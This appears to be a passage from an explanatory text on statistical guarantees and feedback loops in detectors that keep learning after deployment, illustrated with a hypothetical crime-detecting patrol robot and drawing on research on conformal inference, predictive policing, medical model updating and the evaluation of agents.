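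Suppose the robot chooses among ten alert thresholds and 10,000 people cross the square each day. Over 100 days, the formula allows about 2,150 more mistakes than the best fixed threshold would have made, or 0.2% of a million people. The regret bound would still hold if all 2,150 fell on one day, and on that day the robot would flag more than 20% of innocent people.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) describes one way to convert ordinary learners into ones with small regret on every interval, including short ones. But short intervals are hard for any learner. The formula would allow even a robot that started afresh one morning about 215 extra mistakes in that one day. That is more than two for every 100 people, compared with a tested false-alarm rate of one in 100.

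Regret is also relative to the best of the ten thresholds, so if that threshold flags 3% of innocent people in winter, a robot with no regret can flag 3% too. "Best" here means fewest mistakes overall, and a robot that never alerts can make the fewest.

Regret and error rates can diverge even further when the loss measures distance instead of counting mistakes. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) discusses an example where the right answer is always some fixed number *S* and the learner predicts *S* + 1/√*t* in round *t*. Its average regret shrinks to zero, but its prediction is always above *S*, so its error rate never approaches the target. The learner in that example is too cautious, but the same thing can happen in the more harmful direction. If every innocent person scored exactly 60 and the robot's threshold rose through 59, 59.3 and 59.4 without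 ever reaching 60, the robot would flag everybody while its average regret shrank to zero. The paper proves that a stricter version of regret does control the error rate, and *A Black-Box Reduction from Regret to Multi-Level Coverage* (2026) extends this to several error levels at once. Anyone offered a regret bound for a detector therefore needs to know which kind of regret it uses.

### Adaptive conformal inference

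A more direct approach is to adjust the machine whenever its error rate strays from a target. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) does this for conformal prediction, a family of methods that put a range around each prediction so that the truth falls outside it at a chosen rate. Ordinary conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning that the cases are equally likely to come in any order, but the adaptive version does not.

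Applied to false alarms, it would work as follows. The robot keeps the suspicion scores of recent innocent people and sets its alert threshold so that a share α*ₜ* of those scores lies above it. After each innocent person it updates that share:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

Here α is the target rate, err*ₜ* is 1 if the robot flagged the person and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, a false alarm lowers α*ₜ* by 0.00495 and raises the threshold. Each innocent person the robot does not flag raises α*ₜ* by 0.00005 and lowers the threshold slightly. It takes 99 such people to cancel one false alarm, so the false alarm rate settles at one in 100.

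Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* cases the average error rate differs from the target by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(*T*γ). With these numbers and a starting value of 1%, this bound is 199/*T*, or about two percentage points after 10,000 innocent people and 0.02 points after a million. The proof assumes nothing about how the data arise, and the bound holds even if the rest of the robot keeps learning.

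The robot achieves it partly by not alerting at all for a while. Starting from 1%, three false alarms in quick succession push α*ₜ* below zero, which makes the threshold infinite. The robot then alerts to no one until it has passed nearly 100 innocent people, and it misses any thief who walks by in that time. Its total number of false alarms since its first day can therefore never exceed its target by more than three, but the guarantee does not cover the detection rate.

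The allowance is larger over a period that begins later, because α*ₜ* can climb while the robot raises few false alarms. In the worst case, the robot could raise about 200 false alarms above the target, for a false-alarm rate of 3% over a day with 9,950 innocent people, or about 40% over an hour with 500. The rule also pushes the rate up when it is below the target. In a square where the robot could easily manage 0.2%, it would lower its threshold until it flagged 1% of innocent people. The robot could also average 1% by flagging all 100 couriers and no other innocent person.

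Gibbs and Candès also give a result about short-term errors, but it needs more assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists them: the size of the shift is known, the data follow a particular kind of random process, and nobody refits the underlying model. A learning robot violates the third assumption because it is designed to keep refitting its model. The paper says none of the three can reasonably be expected in practice, and replaces the result with one that doesn't need them.

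### When the true answers are late or missing

The update rule uses err*ₜ*, so each judgment has to be checked before the robot judges the next person. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, where predictions can always be checked against the next day's prices. For shares in Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the method stayed near its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a version without the updates missed it badly.

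To control its false-alarm rate, the robot could treat everyone it does not flag as innocent and be wrong about only five of some 9,855 people. For each person it does flag, it needs prompt, correct information on whether that person was innocent. If officers recorded half of the false alarms as justified, the robot would hold the recorded rate at 1% while the true rate was about 2%. Controlling the detection rate the same way would require prompt information about offenders whom nobody stopped.

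El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analyse delayed feedback in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. If the answer about each case arrives τ cases later, the updates split into τ separate sequences, each of which learns only from its own cases. Suppose 200 people walk past while an officer checks one alert. Each of the 200 sequences can then produce three false alarms before it stops raising alarms, so the robot could flag 600 innocent people on its first day, about 6%. In their simulations, a long delay did less harm when conditions changed slowly, because past errors remained informative for longer.

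Police feedback arrives late, and the length of the delay depends on whether the alarm was correct. An officer may dismiss a false alarm on the spot, while proof of an offence waits for a laboratory or a court. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves for its own monitoring method that late feedback is harmless if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, a condition that police feedback does not meet. Some feedback may never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that cannot keep track of every pending case and so lose some of the feedback.

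Random checks can replace feedback on the machine's own decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that either makes a prediction and gets no feedback, or makes no prediction and requests the true answer. If it requests the answer at random in a share *T*^(−1/3) of cases, where *T* is the number of cases, its expected success rate falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as *T* grows. For a million people, that means about 10,000 checks. Human reviewers could do these checks from video for offences that a camera can see. The proof assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. Thieves who watch what the robot reacts to and adjust their methods would violate that assumption.

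### Guarantees for a series of versions

Another way to get a guarantee is to let the machine change only at set points and to test every version. Testing each version at the usual confidence level is not enough. If thirty proposed versions are all too error-prone and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 79%.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, solve this problem by limiting the total risk across all versions. Their method freezes each proposed version, runs it on newly simulated cases in which the right answer is "no", and calculates an upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate. The version enters service only if the bound is below the limit in every scenario. The test becomes stricter each time, so the thirtieth version has 1/900 of the first version's chance of passing wrongly.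 These chances add up to a finite total, which Sun and colleagues set at 0.5% for the whole life of the system, however many versions anyone proposes.

One test of the method used two AI analysts, one that decided whether two drug products were equivalent and one that decided whether a new feature in a shopping app worked. Each had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Without the method the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, and with it they stayed at or below 4.5%. The best valid updates would have increased the analysts' power to detect real effects, and the analysts using the method still gained 82% of that increase in one case and 96% in the other. Reusing one fixed set of simulated cases was less safe, and in the drug example it let through a version above the target in 20% of the runs.

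Sun and colleagues require the system's memory to stay frozen while a version is in service, so a patrol robot that met this condition would no longer learn on the street and would change only through release updates. The guarantee also covers only the simulated scenarios. In the drug example, the approved versions did well on most scenarios they had not encountered, with a worst rate of 5.8%, but the statisticians knew a great deal about how such data behave. Simulating every kind of innocent person in a city square is much harder, as the missing couriers showed.

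Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, give a weaker guarantee that allows faster improvement. They limit the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm. In tests on question answering and programming, a gate that accepted any update with a higher score let in inferior ones 45.59% of the time on average, compared with 2.78% for their gate. Even if few accepted updates are harmful, one of them could still be disastrous.

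Some machines adapt continuously, so they have no separate versions to approve. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) track such a machine's average error since deployment and raise a warning when that error clearly exceeds the original model's error in testing. When they fed image classifiers increasingly noisy pictures, adaptation delayed unacceptable error but did not prevent it. When they made one classifier adapt too fast, it soon put every picture in the same class, which triggered the warning.

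The monitor measures the whole change since the test, so a warning does not show whether the change came from the machine's learning or from its environment. The monitor can also be slow to detect a change, because it averages over the machine's entire service. A robot with an error rate of 1% for 100 days and then 3% for ten would average only about 1.2%.

### Which claims need which assumptions

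The table sets out what someone would have to establish before relying on each kind of claim about the robot.

| Claim about the robot | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Its false-alarm rate in the test was between 0.6% and 1.5% | Independent verdicts in the test |
| Its rate is still in that range | Also the same machine and the same kind of crowd |
| Learning has raised or lowered the rate by a given amount | A frozen copy run on the same people, and the truth about those on whom the versions disagree |
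| Thirty small updates have raised the rate to at most 4% | A count of changed verdicts on an unchanged population |
| Its long-run rate stays near 1% | Prompt and correct answers about the people it flags |
| No version above the limit has probably ever been in service | No learning between tests, and simulations that match the street |

Mathematics can prove that each claim follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether a particular robot meets them, even if it has a good record. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) concerns a detector of computer network intrusions that keeps adapting. Its approval gates let through no observed harmful updates in 506 cases, whereas 39% of updates were harmful when every one went into service. If the 506 cases were independent, the true rate of harmful updates would probably be below 0.6%. But many came from the same few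 simulated runs, so the paper draws no such conclusion.

Checking an assumption can also require the same missing information that made the assumption necessary. Schirmer and colleagues built a monitor that can work without true answers by using the machine's uncertainty as a sign of error. This is valid only if the uncertainty separates right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the method assumes. They could confirm that it usually did, because their pictures came with the correct labels.

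## Models and simulations of detectors that learn from their own alerts

A patrol robot that learns from its own alerts creates a feedback loop. It raises an alert, an officer stops or searches the person and records what turned up, and an update changes the robot to fit the record. The updated robot then picks the next people for officers to check, so each version determines what the next version can learn. Researchers have studied such loops mostly with models and simulations. The builder of a simulation knows the truth about every case and can count the misses, which is a great advantage over working from police records.

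### What the record leaves out

On its first day in the square the robot flags about 145 people, 45 of them offenders, and nobody checks the 9,855 it doesn't flag. Medical statisticians have long called this problem verification bias, because a hospital confirms who has a disease only among the patients it sends for the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of selective labels in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and warns that scoring a model only on the checked cases can badly misstate its performance on everyone else.

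Whoever programs the updates has to decide how to label the unchecked people. One option is to count them all as innocent. This mislabels only five people, but those five are the offenders it is most important for the robot to learn to detect. Suppose some thieves pass goods to a partner with a pram, and 10 of every 20 people who do this are thieves. The robot can't tell which 10. It flags 14 of the 20, and officers confirm seven thieves. The three it missed are recorded as innocent, so the record shows seven thieves in 20, or 35%, instead of the true 50%. A robot that learns from this record will give such people lower scores. If it then flags only 10 of the next 20, the record will show five thieves, or 25%, and the scores will drop again.

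The thieves have not changed, but an analyst who saw only the record would think the pram trick was going out of use. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes the general problem, in which selective labels systematically hide some results and so can make the world appear to have changed. The analyst would then mistake the robot's learning drift for environment drift.

The programmer could instead drop the unchecked people and train only on the 145 whom officers checked. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a deliberately tiny example to show how badly this can go. In a version set in the square, everyone is an offender. Nine in ten behave one way and the rest another, and the machine can learn only how much more suspicious the rarer behaviour is than the common one. If it were trained on correct labels for everybody, it would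 settle on no difference and flag them all. But once it rates the rarer behaviour as even slightly more suspicious, it flags only the people who behave that way. Every one of them is guilty, so training on their results increases the difference as far as the machine's settings allow. The machine then misses the 90% of offenders who behave the common way, even though all its alerts are correct.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst, within limits, about the people nobody checked. If someone can establish that between 0% and 2% of the people the robot does not flag are offenders, training can guard against the least favourable rate in that range. They prove that repeatedly retraining this way keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that full information would have produced. The bound tightens as the range narrows or as more people are checked. In their simulated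 lending application, the method closely matched retraining with complete labels. For a crime detector, the range would have to come from a source other than its own alerts, such as victims' reports or random checks of video.

Recovering the hidden results exactly is harder. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does it under two assumptions. Apart from randomness, the decision to check someone must depend only on recorded information, and every kind of person must have some chance of being checked. An officer who also relies on someone's facial expression violates the first assumption. A robot with a fixed alert threshold violates the second, because a person who scores 79 when the threshold is 80 has no chance of being checked.

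### Two districts and an urn

The best-known mathematical model of the loop, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), describes software that sends officers to the districts where it predicts crime and then learns from what they find. The software chooses places and doesn't classify the people in them, so it has no false-alarm rate like the robot's. It is most like a robot that learns its own patrol route. But the same arithmetic can apply to kinds of people, since a robot that flags couriers more often will find more of the offences that couriers commit.

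In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and the goal is for each district to get patrols in proportion to its crime. An urn holds balls labelled A or B. Each morning the software draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball for the same district. B's share of the balls is therefore both the software's estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that B gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues generously assume that the officer finds crime at the true rate wherever he goes.

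If the two districts have equal crime rates, patrols should be split equally, but the urn does not tend toward that split. An early lucky find in B leads to more visits there, which lead to more finds, and once the urn holds many balls, later finds barely change the proportions. The long-run split is random, with odds that depend only on the starting balls. With one ball for each district at the start, B is as likely to end up with 5% of the patrols as with 50%. With ten balls each, B's final share falls between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. An officer who chose a district each day by coin toss would eventually learn that the rates are equal.

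The problem is worse when the two districts have different crime rates. If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 20%, B should get two thirds of the patrols. The urn starts with ten balls for each district. To keep the sums short, this example updates it every 100 days with the average number of finds. In the first 100 days, the officer visits each district 50 times and finds five crimes in A and ten in B. The urn now holds 15 A balls and 20 B balls, so B's share rises to 57%. In the next 100 days, he finds about four crimes in 43 visits to A and 11 in 57 visits to B, and B's share rises to 62%. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a corrected version of the urn, explained below.

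| Time | B's share of patrols, ordinary urn | B's share of patrols, corrected urn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 100 days | 57% | 55% |
| After 400 days | 68% | 60% |
| After 1,000 days | 77% | 63% |
| In the limit | 100% | 67% |

In the ordinary urn model, the share of patrols sent to the district with more crime passes the correct level after about a year and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that the model eventually sends every patrol to that district, however small the difference in crime, and give the example of 10% against 11%.

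That result describes the limit, which may take a very long time to approach. With ten balls each and rates of 10% and 11%, the average trend would need trillions of days to give B 90% of the patrols. Over any period a police force cares about, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime. The trend is much faster if the software gradually discards past data. If each ball has a 1% chance of vanishing every day, B would reach 90% in roughly six years. But the urn would then hold only about ten balls, so one district's balls could all vanish by chance, and the officer would never go there again.

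Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model, with the same 1% forgetting rule, for two districts of Oakland, California, that had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7% of them to the first district. The model instead converged on sending all of them there, and Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting.

Residents' reports weaken the effect, because they keep arriving from a district even when no officer goes there. They do not remove it, because the district with more patrols still gets extra finds on top of its reports. Let λ be A's share of reported crime and κ the total weight of reports from both districts, divided by the weighted difference between their discovery rates. A's long-run share of patrols is then

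*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ).

With rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, and equal weight on reports and discoveries, λ is 1/3 and κ is 3. A gets about 27% of the patrols and B gets 73%. B's correct share is 67%, and it would get 100% if the software learned from discoveries alone. With rates of 10% and 11%, B gets 53.6% instead of the correct 52.4%, an error that hardly matters.

This assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which reporting rates vary by district. Districts whose residents reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

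With the correction in the table's last column, the software draws a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and adds a ball for that crime to the urn only if the second ball belongs to the other district. If B gets 90% of the patrols, the software discards 90% of the crimes found in B and 10% of those found in A. If *p* is B's share of patrols, new B balls arrive at a rate of *p* × (B's crime rate) × (1 − *p*), and new A balls at (1 − *p*) × (A's crime rate) × *p*. Both rates contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates alone. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the software keeps all of them.

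The filter acts on the data going in, so a police force could use it without altering the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing systems, by simulating a year 300 times. Patrol rates fluctuated around the right split when the filter was used, though still with a lot of noise, whereas without it they varied wildly between runs and didn't converge on that split. Discarding finds is wasteful, so the software could instead keep them all and give each one less weight the more often police visit the district.

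Neither version helps with a district that police never visit, because there is no data from it to keep or weight. The patrol robot has the same problem with everyone who scores below its alert threshold, so the correction would work only if some of those people were also checked at random.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

The urn model leaves out almost everything about a real city. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. The algorithm, which derives from earthquake research, gives each square on a map a background crime rate. Every recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in its square, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. One objection to this analogy, repeated in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), is that seismographs are everywhere and will detect an earthquake wherever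 it happens. Police, however, find crime mainly where they patrol.

To see what the police records missed, Lum and Isaac made an independent estimate of drug crime by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a made-up list of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But two areas, whose residents were largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Working from the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This result doesn't depend on a feedback loop, because the algorithm was reproducing a skew already in its data.

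Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop to the simulation. Each day in 2011, they increased the crimes observed in the targeted squares by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later predictions. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the squares it was already targeting. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but not how much they would find. The survey is also national, and drug use in Oakland may follow a different pattern.

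PredPol objected that its customers don't use the software this way. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that it does not predict drug crimes because these "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". This is a fair objection to treating the simulation as a description of PredPol in use, but the company also concedes the main point, that software trained on selectively enforced crimes would learn the pattern of enforcement. Some readers asked whether the study applied to software trained on crime reports instead of arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

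Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used records from a real deployment in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police got a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time to spare. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police mostly learn about from victims.

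The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to more crime in the boxes it chose. The number of arrests per crime supports this explanation, since it was about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

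This trial is much better evidence than a simulation for comparing an algorithm with an analyst, because officers made real arrests and chance decided which map they used. But it can't show whether either map led to fair arrests. If the algorithm's and the analysts' choices were biased to the same degree, the trial would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The Markup (2021), which says the research was done by PredPol's founders, also reads it as claiming only that the software was no worse than human analysts.

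The trial is weaker still as a test for runaway feedback. The algorithm learned from reported property crimes, and the urn model predicts only a mild effect when reports dominate. Each division also switched between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps from day to day. The analysts could probably see anything that the algorithm's patrols added to the crime records, so a growing skew could have affected both maps equally. The trial was also short, lasting at most 239 days in any division.

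The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible. Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so the record of them depends heavily on where officers look, while a burglary usually enters the record wherever it happens. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if such software learns from arrests or from crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. A patrol robot that learns from searches following its own alerts resembles the Oakland case, because its data also depend on where searches happen.

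In a newer study, Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where past crime was highest. Both had feedback problems. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might reverse the ranking. In some cases the feedback led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and on which crimes are recorded.

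Semsar and colleagues also discuss a study by Chapman and colleagues that isolates the effect of the feedback. Chapman's team scattered crimes at random and ran PredPol's algorithm on them. Clearer hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the team removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues caution that the simulated police went only to the ten top-ranked areas, so the hot spots may reflect a shortage of officers as much as a flaw in the algorithm.

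### When people react to the detector

In the urn model, crime stays the same whatever the police do. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that change the thing they predict. Their opening example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it predicts is risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

In their framework, the population depends on the model in use. Retraining means fitting the best model to the population that the previous model produced, and a model is stable if retraining returns the same model. In one of their worked examples, recast here as a loan, a borrower has a 70% chance of default before the bank does anything, and each percentage point by which the model's estimate exceeds 50% adds a tenth of a point to the real risk. The model first estimates 70%, which raises the real risk to 72%. After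 retraining on the results, it estimates 72%, and the risk becomes 72.2%. After a few more rounds, both settle at about 72.2%, and the model is stable.

But a model that predicted a 75% risk would have a smaller squared error, the usual measure, even though the real risk would then be only 72.5%. This is because the prediction pushes the borrower closer to certain default, and people whose behaviour is nearly certain are easier to predict. So when a machine influences the people it judges, a low error rate may mean that the machine has become a better judge or that it has made people more predictable.

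Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the measure of error is smooth, it curves upwards strongly enough around its lowest point, and the population does not react too much to a small change in the model. Specifically, εβ/γ must be less than 1, where ε is the strength of the population's reaction, β is how sharply the training signal changes with the data, and γ is the curvature. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

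Thieves react in the opposite direction to the borrower, since they avoid whatever the robot looks for. Suppose they hide goods either under coats or in prams, and each month the robot divides its attention between the two in proportion to last month's thefts. Thieves would use coats for 80% of thefts if the robot paid no attention to coats, and each percentage point of attention lowers that share by half a point. If the robot starts with 80% of its attention on coats, the share of coat thefts goes to 40%, 60%, 50% and 55% in successive months, and both the share and the robot's attention to coats eventually settle at about 53%. If each point of attention instead lowers the share by a full point, coat thefts alternate between zero and 80%, and the robot's attention always matches the previous month's thefts rather than the current month's.

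The example makes the robot's task easier by letting it learn how every theft was done, including those it missed. With selective labels, it would mainly see the methods it already looked for. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same population, whereas thieves remember what worked last year. And it assumes that the population changes smoothly, without modeling what people want, which *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies as the theory's main difference from models of people who adapt strategically. But if thieves share news of a blind spot, many may change methods in one evening.

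Rich argued for field records on the grounds that criminals change their methods. Here the detector itself causes them to change, and a locked robot can do so too. Thieves have more time to study a robot that never changes, so learning may be the only way to keep up with them, even if the learning never settles.

### Retraining on outcomes the machine has changed

A machine's alert can also change what is recorded about the person it flagged. Medical researchers have studied this most closely. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctors believe it, they may switch from treatment to palliative care. The patient then dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

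They simulated this with data on 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor followed it, the program changed the patient's label to "died" before the next update. After each update, they reset the model's threshold to keep its false-alarm rate at 20%, judged by the available labels. Because those labels now counted many false alarms as correct, the real false-alarm rate, measured on separate, clean test data, kept climbing. The AUC, a standard score for how well a model ranks cases by risk, stayed flat because the threshold was getting worse while the ranking stayed about the same.

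Without the feedback, a model that kept updating did much better over two decades of data than one trained on the first two years and never changed, but with the feedback the unchanged model did better. False alarms rose most under the method closest to learning in service, which adjusted the model once after each new batch, using only that batch. Retraining on all the data since the beginning was safer, because the many correct old labels limited how much new labels could change the model. The damage also built up more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

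Something similar could happen to the patrol robot if officers trusted it enough to record every alert as an offence. The first day's record would show 145 offenders instead of 45 and no false alarms, and the robot would learn to flag more people like the 100 innocent people it had flagged. Officers who search flagged people until they find some minor offence would have much the same effect.

A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), points out that such a model can seem stable, or even seem to improve, when scored against the recorded labels. A silent trial can't reveal the problem either, because the hospital runs the model on real patients but hides its predictions from the doctors, so the predictions can't affect care. A test of the patrol robot with actors, or with alerts that nobody answers, would also miss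 the problem.

The simulations also suggest setting a cautious threshold and having people check the alerts. In the intensive-care data, the threshold that scored best at the start had a false-alarm rate of 19%, but a more cautious one with a rate of 9% did better in the long run. Human checking helped more than caution alone. When people corrected a random half of the false alarms from a model with a 20% false-alarm rate, it deteriorated less than an uncorrected model with a 10% rate, even though the same number of errors reached the record at first. Most of the results assume the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a false label, so they show how the damage happens but probably exaggerate its speed.

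Some loops stay within bounds. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) derives limits on how far retraining on a model's own outputs can amplify a bias if the model stays well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In the 2020 simulations by Adam and colleagues, calibration got worse with updating, so those models no longer met the condition for those limits.

Correct alerts can distort the record too. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when people act on a risk score and someone then updates the score from the results. Suppose the robot correctly flags a man who is about to steal a bag, and an officer walks over in time to deter him. Because nothing is stolen, the officer records a false alarm, and the robot learns not to flag men like him. The more often police prevent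 the crimes it predicts, the more of its correct alerts will be recorded as false.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated the size of this effect for CHARTwatch, a system in real use that predicts which patients on the medical wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to judge how often an alert had prevented harm, then simulated retraining with a range of values for that rate. In the simulation closest to the real system, which assumed that about 10% of alerts had prevented harm, each retraining lowered AUC by less than two percentage points. This was far less than in the worst cases in the earlier simulations, but the losses accumulated over repeated retraining.

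Both teams found a similar remedy. In 2020, Adam and colleagues got their best results by discarding every new case the model had flagged and retraining it on the rest. Colacci and colleagues discarded the data on flagged patients who had not deteriorated, and concluded that this may help. A hospital can do this because it finds out what happened to the patients its model did not flag. Police mostly find out about the people the robot did flag, so discarding those cases would leave very little to train it on.

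## Experiments on systems that learn from experience

The simulated hospitals and cities show how a detector's alerts can spoil the data it learns from, but finding out whether a real system gets better or worse with experience requires testing it before and after it learns. Most recent experiments of this kind use AI agents, programs that let a language model plan a task, call software tools and act on the results. None of the agents described here detects crime, but they change in some of the same ways as the patrol robot, through their memory, instructions and procedures, and the experimenters can check their answers.

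### Testing the same system twice

*DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for agents that do professional work for clients. It has no results yet, but the design would suit almost any system that learns. Before the learning starts, the evaluators fix the earlier version, the experience it may learn from, the budget for the update, the main measures of success and the test tasks. The system does some work, the evaluators judge it, and the system updates itself from the permitted experience. The earlier and updated versions then attempt the same new tasks.

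For the patrol robot, the evaluators would save the tested version and let a copy learn from a fixed number of alerts, say 500, and the officers' findings. They would fix the number because a large enough update might improve the robot whatever it had experienced. They would choose the false-alarm rate and the detection rate as their measures in advance, so that the maker couldn't report only whichever one improved. For the final test, they would film a new crowd and new staged offences.

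An update alone doesn't show that a system has learned anything useful. Li and colleagues distinguish storage, adaptation and learning, using the example of an agent that writes software. The agent stores a fact when it records that a client uses version 3.10 of the programming language Python, and it adapts when it uses that version for that client's project. It learns if, after repeated trouble with incompatible versions, it develops a check that prevents the same errors for new clients. A patrol robot would store a courier's face after an officer dismissed an alert about that courier, and adapt by no longer flagging the courier. It would learn only if it also stopped flagging couriers it had never seen.

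Repeating the original test can't distinguish these. The robot flagged 20 of the 2,000 innocent people in that test. If it memorised those 20 faces and changed nothing else, it would flag nobody in a repeat, and its false-alarm rate would seem to have dropped from 1% to zero, though it would still be 1% in the square. Li and colleagues therefore keep new test tasks separate from the tasks the system learned from and close paraphrases of them. An actor repeating the same theft in a different jacket would probably count as a close paraphrase.

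Human help can also be mistaken for learning by the robot. If officers begin to screen out weak alerts before anyone counts them, the police service may improve without any improvement in the robot.

Running both versions on the same people, as in the frozen-copy comparison, also makes a small change easier to detect. Suppose learning has raised the robot's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%. If the evaluators used a separate crowd for each version, they would need about 7,700 innocent people per crowd to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If they instead ran both versions on one recording of innocent people, and 0.6% of those people were flagged only by the learned version and 0.1% only by the frozen copy, they would need about 2,200 people in total.

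Li and colleagues also want evaluators to check whether the system has lost abilities and how it responds to wrong feedback. If test tasks have leaked into the material the system learned from, or if evaluators cannot separate the system's own changes from human help, they should report that they cannot attribute the result to learning.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The check for lost abilities is necessary because a system can lose one ability by learning another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in simple neural networks in 1989 as catastrophic interference. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks, and an ordinary training step adjusts them to reduce the error on the current examples without checking the effect on older ones.

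A robot with two parameters is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it gives 85 points for handing over a package and 5 for repeatedly looking around, and sends an alert when the total reaches 80. A drug dealer who does both scores 90. A courier who only hands over packages scores 85, so the robot wrongly flags him. After officers have dismissed enough of these alerts, training cuts the package parameter to 70. Couriers now score 70 and dealers 75, so the robot no longer flags either group, even though nobody labeled a dealer innocent.

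If the training had also included some old cases of dealers, it could have raised the other parameter from 5 to 20. Couriers would then score 70 and dealers 90, and the robot would classify both correctly. So the robot could have retained both lessons, but it lost one because it was trained on them at different times.

One remedy is to mix old cases into the new training, and another is to limit changes to the parameters that old tasks depend on. Many current agents instead leave the language model unchanged and keep what they learn in notes, instructions or small programs. This protects the parameters, but later lessons can still interfere with earlier ones. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) had agents write reusable procedures from their experience. The best method scored 23.6% when it learned from all the experience together and 22.1% when it learned from the same experience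 in stages. The gap is small and might be due to chance, but it is in the direction that interference would produce.

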